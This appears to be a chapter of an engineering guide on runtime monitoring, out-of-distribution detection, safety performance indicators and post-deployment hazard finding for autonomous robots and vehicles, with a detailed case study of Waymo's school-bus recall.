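The definition of the test object weakens those tests. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with something larger. The authority can order additional scenarios and should ask why the manufacturer chose that size.

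The Commission's reasons for lifting the cap also partly support Eriksson's criticism. It cites advances in technology and new rules for steering and braking, but no safety record from the vehicles already registered. In a staged release, the authority should decide before the first stage which results would justify the next one and which would require taking the vehicles off the road. Otherwise, the public, including pedestrians who can't opt out as passengers can, bears the risk of an experiment without the benefit of its results.

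## How is the environment monitored during operation?

A safety case rests on assumptions about the conditions in which a system will run, and nobody can confirm all of them before release. For example, a hospital robot's engineers may assume that the floor will be dry and the battery will last all day. A runtime monitor is a separate check that tests such assumptions during operation and can slow the system, stop it or call for help.

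*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a robot monitor as a system that turns everything the robot has observed and done so far into a score and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. A good monitor raises few false alarms and detects real problems early. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

### Three things to watch

Engineers monitor the conditions around the system, how closely its inputs resemble the training data, and the health of the system itself. They can often give each one two thresholds, like the action level and the limit for workplace noise. For the hospital robot, these might be:

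| What the monitor watches | Example of a measurement | Response at the action level | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside | Light in the corridor | Slow down | Wait in the nearest bay |
| Resemblance to training data | Distance of a camera image from the training images | Slow down and save the image | Stop relying on the camera |
| The robot's health | Battery charge | Accept no new deliveries | Go to the charger |

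*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store and closely follows this pattern. At the first radiation threshold, the robot slows down but continues its patrol. At the second, it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. A low battery also ends the mission.

The comparison with noise has limits because noise damages hearing over months or years, which gives an employer time to respond to a reading. A robot may have about a second to respond, so its action level has to leave enough distance to stop.

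The second row, resemblance to the training data, also differs from noise because it has no natural unit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains why engineers still need to monitor it. Suppose a car built for Europe misreads a road sign. The sign might be Chinese, and so outside the operating domain. It might be a European sign that is rare in the training images, or one that the model failed to learn despite having enough examples. A monitor that checks only the car's location and the weather would miss the last two cases. A check for resemblance could catch the rare sign, but probably not the badly learned one, because that sign resembles the training images.

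Some important quantities cannot be measured during operation. For example, a robot cannot record that it has missed a person, because it would have to detect the person to do so. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, suggest using substitutes, such as disagreement between several models, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed. These show when a missed detection is more likely, but they don't show whether one has happened.

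### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

In Stage 7 of SACE, engineers plan for a system that leaves its operating domain while still running autonomously. They start by describing what lies outside that domain. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a storm blows a drone out to sea and it loses contact with its base. If the drone normally lands when it loses contact, it will land in the water.

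Next, the engineers decide how the system will recognise the boundary, which may require an indirect measurement. For instance, a car with a limit on rainfall could use the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers, and treat the threshold for fast wiping as the limit. Hawkins and colleagues accept this because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the real limit. The engineers should also check what the sensor reports when it is dirty or broken, since its maker designed it for comfort, not safety.

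Boundaries can also be vague. An agricultural robot may be able to work in rain but not in snow, with no clear rule for sleet.

Hawkins and colleagues have engineers test four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, report a boundary that isn't there or miss a real one, or keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. This gives 24 possible errors.

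A system can switch rapidly between modes if it holds each conclusion about its environment too briefly. If the hospital robot stops below 100 lux and restarts above 100 lux, a flickering lamp could make it stop and start repeatedly. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving a mode and returning to it. For example, the robot might stop below 100 lux and restart only after ten seconds above 130 lux.

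### Crossing the edge

The engineers then examine each way the system can move between four states:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **System in control** | Normal operation | Higher risk, so it should be brief |
| **Person in control** | The system may take over again | The system must refuse to take over |

An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width might repeatedly cross the boundary of the conditions it can handle. It could keep control after the channel becomes too narrow for it, or hand over to the crew in open water when they aren't ready. It might avoid both problems by choosing a wider route.

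Handing control to a person is often the weakest part of the plan. A driver may need 35 seconds to steady the steering, and a car at 100 km/h travels nearly a kilometre in that time. Hawkins and colleagues say that operators lose skills they rarely use, and that handovers tend to happen in difficult conditions. An operator may also misunderstand a safe manoeuvre and override it. The nuclear robot's designers avoid this by having it ignore operators' commands above the first radiation threshold, but then nobody can correct the robot if its radiation sensor is wrong.

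Finally, engineers choose a strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise. A satellite that loses contact can point its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the ground, then listen for commands. A car in a flash flood can't escape as easily. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to record who has accepted the remaining risk, because the people who judge it acceptable are usually not the passengers and pedestrians who bear it.

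### How a detector recognises unfamiliar input

A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. Many detectors of unfamiliar input measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the list of features for the new image x, and μ is the average list for the training images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A difference from the average counts for less if the training images also varied a lot in that way.

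Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the average by 3 in the first feature has a distance of 3/2, or 1.5. An image that differs by 3 in the second has a distance of 3/0.5, or 6. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags only the second image.

To set the threshold, engineers collect fresh images from inside the operating domain and calculate the distance for each. If they are willing to flag 2 percent of familiar images by mistake, they choose the distance that 98 percent of these images stay below. They then test the detector on unfamiliar images to see how many it flags. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating both the false alarm rate and the detection rate in the requirement instead of asking for a "robust" detector. The detection rate is much less certain, because it depends on which unfamiliar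 images the engineers thought to collect.

Other monitors track the system's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which looks for failures in robots whose actions vary a lot from moment to moment. One warning sign is conflict between successive plans, for example if the robot first plans to pass a box on the left and then on the right.

### Do detectors work on realistic changes?

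Researchers often evaluate these detectors using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing achieves 50 percent, and a perfect detector achieves 100 percent.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tested a detector that flags scenes unfamiliar to software that predicts how other road users will move. On data that included new cities and weather, the detector correctly ranked the unfamiliar scene as stranger than the familiar one in about 71 percent of pairs, compared with 56.8 percent for an earlier method. This is a clear improvement, but the detector still ranks about 29 percent of pairs incorrectly.

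*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in medical imaging, out-of-distribution detectors tend to miss things that don't resemble what the model is looking for. The researchers trained models to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, and tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink marks or colour charts. With one of these methods, the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5 percent higher for red ink than for black ink.

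The missed marks weren't harmless. Purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9.

Anthony and colleagues also ran a more controlled test using a model trained to identify enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They added squares to the images, and the detector was better at finding bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the pattern reversed. This is good evidence that the model's task influences what the detector can find.

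This may be because colour changes mostly affected features that already varied widely in training, and the Mahalanobis distance formula gives those features little weight. Methods based on such features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the marks had dissimilar colours, while methods based on the model's confidence lost 1.5. The confidence methods weren't necessarily better overall, because many had low scores for both kinds of mark. Removing the features most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods, but engineers have to know which variation to remove.

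*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a model trained to tell people from trolleys can be unsure which it sees without recognising that it sees neither. It might also confidently classify a floor scrubber as a trolley. The objection is convincing for detectors meant to find new kinds of object. For safety, though, engineers mainly need to know whether the robot's response will be dangerous, and treating a scrubber as a trolley may be safe if the robot avoids both.

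A monitor's false alarm rate can change after engineers set its threshold. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms, using thresholds that should have wrongly flagged 5 percent of successful attempts. On new attempts, a monitor that checked whether the arm was still moving wrongly flagged about 7 percent. A monitor that read the model's internal features wrongly flagged an average of 26.5 percent on tasks it hadn't seen. A hospital should therefore measure the false alarm rate in its own corridor before relying on the supplier's figure.

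### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the domain. The monitor catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. In 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are outside the domain, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are inside, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them.

The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5 percent

About 21 of every 22 alarms are false, although both of the monitor's error rates look low, because 2 percent of the familiar inputs is far more than the total number of unfamiliar ones. Even if the monitor caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, only 4.8 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000 familiar inputs.

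If the hospital robot checks one image a second on a five-minute trip, it will raise about six false alarms per trip, or 240 over its 40 daily trips. Stopping for 30 seconds each time would add three minutes to every delivery. A person who had to review each alarm would soon expect it to be false and might approve it without looking. The hospital might then raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, and lose its protection against the real cases.

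Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when acting on an alarm is worth the delay. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. One robot failed in about 137 of every 1,000 attempts. The movement monitor caught about 121 of these failures and reduced the penalty by roughly 0.09 each time by ending the attempt early, or about 11 in total. Each false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot had to reset and try again. The monitor would therefore break even at about nine false alarms among the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, or 1 percent. It raised about 63, which added 78 to the total penalty.

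Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the successful attempts. But in these simulations, attempts failed only by running out of time. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it would justify many more needless stops. Engineers should therefore calculate the acceptable false alarm rate separately for each hazard.

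### When many systems ask for help at once

An average number of alarms can also mislead, because one event may trigger many at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it's safe to proceed. According to the company's statement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

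A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an operator.

Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo then planned a software update so that the cars would cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it also removes some of those checks, so the company needs evidence that the cars' own decisions at these junctions are safe enough.

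### Combining evidence over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive false flags is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The chance of three correct flags is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. If 1 situation in 1,000 is still outside the domain, about 99 percent of the alarms are now correct.

Real errors are rarely independent, however, because successive images are similar. Suppose that after each false flag, the next image has an 80 percent chance of another. Three false flags in a row then have a probability of 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.3 percent, and only about 6 percent of the alarms are correct. A different kind of evidence, such as wheel slip on a floor that looks wet, may help more than more images from the same camera would.

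Waiting for the third flag also delays the response. At one image a second, the third flag comes two seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 1.6 metres in that time. It is safer for the robot to slow down at the first flag and stop at the third.

Longer periods reveal gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of crops around an agricultural robot. Engineers can use a control chart, which plots a measurement over time and marks the range of normal variation. The hospital robot checks 12,000 images a day and normally flags about 240. If the images were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of

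√(12,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 15

A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 286. A day with 300 flags would deserve investigation, even if no single image looked alarming. However, the hospital should base the limit on how much the count actually varies from day to day.

### A simpler controller that can take over

With the Simplex architecture, a system can keep running when its trained component becomes unreliable. A trained controller normally operates the system while a monitor watches it, and a simpler controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. Engineers can check the simpler controller thoroughly because it does much less. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for systems that contain large general-purpose models. It is a research agenda, so it doesn't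 measure how well the design works.

The monitor has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still prevent harm. For the hospital robot, this controller might brake for anything a laser scanner detects in its path, without identifying it. On a wet floor, the robot needs about 3.1 metres to stop for someone walking towards it. The gap closes at 1.8 metres per second, so if the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the gap shrinks by 0.18 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch when the person is about 3.3 metres away.

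In a busy corridor, the robot would then spend much of the day standing still. The simpler controller could instead slow the robot to 0.3 metres per second while there is still enough room. At that speed, the same calculation gives about 1.5 metres, so the robot could keep moving until people came closer.

Hodge and colleagues describe a version in which the monitor repeatedly calculates every position the system could reach in the next short period. If any of them is unsafe, the safety controller takes over. This can provide a mathematical guarantee, but only if its assumptions hold. A proof that assumes a wet floor doesn't apply to spilled oil, and even a perfectly checked controller will get wrong information from a laser scanner that can't detect glass. The monitor and the simpler controller should also use different sensors from the trained controller where possible, because a shared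 fault could cause all three to fail.

The simpler controller's response needs testing too. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a fixed routine in which the robot arm paused, put down anything it was holding and pulled back before trying again. With one robot model, the robot had a reasonable chance at some point of avoiding 14 of 66 failures without the routine and 33 with it. When they deliberately made the same model's movements less accurate, the routine reduced the number from 51 of 87 to 41.

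For the failures that the routine could have prevented, the last good moment to use it was typically around step 64 of 220, but the movement monitor's alarms for that robot came at step 133 on average. By then, it was usually too late to do more than save time.

### When stopping is dangerous

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. A suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Republic describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from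 behind.

If the cars stopped as designed, their designers had treated a standstill as a minimal risk condition in places where it wasn't one. A car on an elevated road should try to reach an exit or a hard shoulder, so it must keep enough steering, braking and sensing after a fault to get there. If it can't, it should at least warn the traffic behind it and tell the passengers whether to stay inside.

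The nuclear inspection robot has a similar weakness. It halts where the radiation exceeds the upper threshold, so anyone who comes to retrieve it may have to enter the most dangerous part of the store. It would often be safer for the robot to back out along the route it has just measured, if it still works well enough.

A system also needs enough energy to reach a safe place. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. A fixed limit such as 10 percent charge may be enough on a clear road but not in a jam. The monitor should compare the remaining charge with the energy needed to reach a safe stopping place, including the expected wait.

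Stopped vehicles can endanger people who aren't near them. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that US regulators are pressing companies to prevent driverless cars from obstructing fire engines and ambulances. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately. One car that pulls over on a narrow street may be safe, but twenty can block an ambulance. Companies should therefore test what happens when a whole fleet tries to reach a minimal risk condition at the same time.

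## How are missed hazards found after deployment?

Analysis before release misses some hazards, and a runtime monitor can respond only to conditions that someone thought to monitor. Engineers therefore keep looking for hazards while the system is in use. They measure whether the claims in the safety case hold, and they collect reports of incidents and near misses.

### Safety performance indicators

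A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The term comes from UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous products. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a value beyond the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of deliveries the hospital robot makes each month, isn't tied to a claim, so a drop in it doesn't contradict the safety case.

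Leading indicators give a warning before anyone gets hurt, while lagging indicators count failures and accidents. The hospital might use both, with thresholds like these invented ones:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps clear of people | Passes within 30 cm of someone while moving | 1 in 1,000 encounters | Leading |
| The camera channel detects people | People the lidar detects but the camera misses | 1 in 500 people | Leading |
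| The fire doorway closes during a fire | Alarms during which the robot blocks the door | Any | Lagging |
| The robot doesn't injure anyone | Injuries that staff or visitors report | Any | Lagging |

To choose indicators, engineers can go through the safety case and ask what would show that each claim is wrong. Herd and Heinemann attribute this approach to Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy. The approach covers only claims that someone wrote down, so the hospital also needs a way to learn about unexpected events.

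### Near misses and incident reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A porter might report that the robot almost clipped a visitor's walking frame. The report should include the time and place, so that engineers can find the sensor data and the software version.

Near misses can reveal missed hazards sooner than injuries because they are more common. If a hospital robot has one near miss a week and one injury for every 50 near misses, the hospital would wait about a year for an injury to reveal a problem but could find it from near misses within weeks. This works only if near misses and injuries have the same causes.

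Official reporting rules may cover only crashes. In the United States, a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. When a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not be covered. NHTSA had to ask Waymo separately for video of such incidents in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

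### From a breach back to the safety case

Suppose the hospital robot passes within 30 cm of someone in 4 of its last 1,000 encounters, when the threshold is 1. The hospital and the supplier could respond as follows:

1. **Limit the danger.** They slow the robot down or take it out of the busiest corridor.
2. **Keep the evidence.** They save the sensor data from all four encounters before the robot overwrites it.
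3. **Find the entry in the hazard log.** If there is one, its controls aren't working as expected. If there isn't, they add one and find out why the earlier analyses missed it.
4. **Mark the affected claims.** The claim that the robot keeps clear of people has lost its support, and so has every claim that depends on it.
5. **Correct the cause.** They also check whether it could affect other robots or other situations.
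6. **Wait for field evidence.** They decide in advance how many encounters without a breach would justify closing the entry.

Someone has to maintain the safety case for this to work. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) say manufacturers should monitor and update the safety argument after deployment as part of a defined process. They criticise treating the argument as something to complete just before release, a view they consider widespread in the car industry. An argument written that late tends to reflect whatever evidence the engineers already have.

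### Confidence that falls quickly and recovers slowly

Herd and Heinemann propose a way to update confidence in a claim automatically. They divide it into belief that the claim is true (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 stands for initial ignorance, and it matters less as observations accumulate. In the paper's example, a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The paper then increases the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

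During simulated driving, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The software adds the new observations to the old ones. If there were violations, it then moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty.

Suppose a claim starts with 38 good frames and no bad ones, which gives a belief of 0.95. The penalty in this example moves a share of that belief equal to the disbelief from the latest ten frames. If two of those ten are violations, the share is 2/12, or about 17 percent.

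| Next ten frames | Belief after adding the observations | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two violations | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Ten good frames raise the belief in the claim by 0.01, while ten frames with two violations lower it by 0.18. Returning to 0.95 then takes 19 sets of ten good frames. Herd and Heinemann chose this imbalance because a violation may mean that the claim is false, whereas a good frame is only weak evidence that it is true.

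A belief of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that the claim has a 77 percent chance of being true. The result is more useful as an alarm. For example, when disbelief exceeds a set level, a fleet's managers could add human supervision or keep the cars away from certain situations.

The method's warnings can last too long when a system has a long record. After a million good frames, two violations in ten frames would still reduce the belief by about a sixth. Under the same assumption about the penalty, the belief would then need about 2.3 million more good frames to return to 0.95. Managers might start to ignore a warning that lasted that long. They could shorten it by giving old evidence less weight, which Herd and Heinemann suggest for indicators that are rarely updated.

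The cone monitor also counts a frame with no cones as good. A long drive on an empty road would therefore increase confidence in the cone detector without testing it. Counting only frames that contain cones would easily correct this.

The simulator is harder to replace because it gives the monitor the position of every cone, which a real car doesn't have. Engineers might look back through the recordings for cones that the car detected only at 10 metres but should have detected at 40, though this would not reveal a cone that it never detected. Herd and Heinemann tried the method in only a few simulated scenarios. The results show that confidence rises and falls as intended, but not that managers would make better decisions with it.

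### How slowly experience accumulates

A record without accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. If events happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). As with the forest drone, engineers set this chance to 5 percent to find the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A record of no events over any distance n is compatible with a true average of three events in that distance. If one event occurs, the upper limit on the event rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

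Suppose the hospital robot travels 4 km a day and the hospital wants to show that it hits someone less than once in 10,000 km. The robot would have to travel 30,000 km without a collision, which would take more than 20 years. A hundred identical robots could cover that distance in 75 days, but their distances could be added together only if they all ran the same software in similar corridors.

Waymo has a much larger fleet. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the company's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. After one week without an event, the upper limit on the rate would still be three events a week. To show that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one, which would take almost three years at that pace.

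A software release can make much of this experience irrelevant, because miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new version only where the behaviour hasn't changed.

The choice of n also matters, because most miles don't include a stopped school bus and so don't test how a car behaves near one. If a fleet has driven more than 100 million miles but encountered only 1,000 stopped buses, a record with no violations would still leave an upper limit of 3 violations per 1,000 buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which is the figure needed for this calculation.

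### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the regulator.

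Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no problem at stopped school buses until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

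Both functions had a sensible purpose. Moving out of the way is helpful when a city bus is trying to pull out, but dangerous when a school bus has stopped so that children can cross. The danger came from how the functions interacted, which is the kind of hazard STPA is meant to find.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts. This is the first known event |
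| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a hotfix without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

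The December recall required no further repairs because the hotfix was already on every car. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour. It knew of 12 related citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own field monitoring, without a citation. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an event in Atlanta on the same day. In that event, a car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove round the front of a school bus and along its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. The two descriptions differ, and neither Waymo nor NHTSA states whether they refer to the same event. NHTSA had one report when it opened the investigation, but it thought similar incidents had likely happened before because the fleet drove so much.

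The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence because cameras on its buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district replied on 20 November, listing five more incidents since Waymo's message and an average of 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. It asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend its service because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according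 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Those five incidents don't prove that the hotfix failed. The rollout began on 5 November and took almost two weeks, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. But the unfinished rollout also made Waymo's assurance premature, and the company had little field evidence that the hotfix worked. A pause at school times would have limited the danger while Waymo collected more evidence.

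The district's count of incidents rose from 19 in November to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If there were about five school weeks in between, the rate had fallen from 1.5 to about 1 a week. Even at the earlier rate, there would have been about a 24 percent chance of five or fewer incidents in that time. The count therefore couldn't show whether the hotfix had helped, but it did show that the hazard remained.

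### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

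The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after. There was no crash. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't determined the probable cause.

The car was right to stop and ask. Correcting how it ranks priorities wouldn't necessarily prevent this incident, because the car acted on false information from a person. As in SACE, the hazard log entry should therefore be "the car passes a school bus with its stop arm out", whatever information the car has.

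People also break this law, as the five human drivers did, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often this happens before it decided on the recall. The comparison is relevant to how much risk the cars add, but it doesn't make their behaviour acceptable. Police can fine human drivers individually, but a fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars until the company corrects it.

### The regulator returns

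On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, RQ26006, in which NHTSA states that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. NHTSA hasn't concluded that the hotfix failed, but it will examine whether the hotfix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

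Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

Both statements can be true because the hotfix had been in place for almost a year by then, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the roughly 36 school weeks after the hotfix, most would have come after it even though the rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.8 a week. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures, because the filing marks the total as confidential.

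Waymo's reply can be tested in a similar way. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the query. With no events in that time, the upper limit is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate Austin had reported. This would be a real improvement if every violation led to a citation, but the first known event didn't lead to one. Violations per bus encountered would be a much better indicator.

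*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide later that month, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

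In both the hand-signal problem and the school-bus problem, a car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. The causes may be unrelated, but after the first school-bus incidents, engineers could have searched for every other situation in which a car must stay stopped until someone signals it to go.

### What earlier work might have caught

The matches in this table are inferences made in hindsight. Waymo may have done some of this work without finding the problem.

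| What went wrong | Practice that might have caught it | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| New predictions made cars conclude that they were blocking a bus | Review of the August release before it went live | A difference between the old and new versions at a stopped school bus |
| Getting out of the way took priority over waiting | STPA | "Proceed" is an unsafe control action while the stop arm is out |
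| A car drove round a bus from a side street | Survey of the operating domain and its scenarios | Cars can approach a bus from the side, where children are getting off |
| A remote worker gave a wrong answer | STPA with remote staff in the control structure | One mistaken answer is enough to send the car past the bus |
| Incidents continued after the hotfix | Safety performance indicator with a threshold set in advance | The hazard was still present, so its entry should stay open |

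Simulation before the August release was probably the best opportunity to find the fault, but a few tests might not have been enough. By the 3/n rule, if the fault appeared in 1 in 100 encounters with a stopped bus, finding it could have taken about 300 varied tests.

A rule could prevent the remote worker's mistake by keeping the car stopped while its own cameras still show flashing lights or a stop arm. A second worker could also check any answer that would allow the car to pass a bus. Either measure would cause some needless waiting, but that seems worth it near a school bus.

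Field monitoring caught the early-departure fault. It picked up an event that hadn't resulted in a citation, and a rise in similar events led engineers to the cause within weeks. But the cars kept driving near school buses for the 38 days between the first known event and the decision to send out a hotfix, and for the 18 more days it took to install the hotfix on every car.

The January incident may be harder for such monitoring to catch. If Waymo counts violations using the car's own record of whether a bus had active signals, a wrong "No" could make an illegal pass look legal. The bus's cameras don't depend on that record, so Waymo could ask school districts for their recordings and compare them with its own logs to find and count the violations its monitoring misses.

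## What must be reviewed again when the system changes?

Waymo's school-bus fault began with a software release. It shows why autonomous systems need management of change, the rule that someone must review and approve a change before it goes live. Process plants have followed this rule for decades, but it needs adapting for trained components because nobody can tell from a description of a change which behaviour it will affect.

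### Management of change in a process plant

Suppose a chemical plant wants to replace a pump with a faster one. Under OSHA's process safety rule, the employer must have a written procedure that covers five points before the change:

1. **Technical basis.** Why does the plant need a faster pump, and how will it work?
2. **Effect on safety and health.** Could the pump overfill the tank or overload the relief valve?
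3. **Operating procedures.** Do operators now have to open a valve more slowly?
4. **Time period.** Is the change permanent or a two-week trial?
5. **Authorisation.** Who has to approve it?

The employer must then update the affected documents and train the affected workers before restarting the process. Larger changes also go through the review before start-up.

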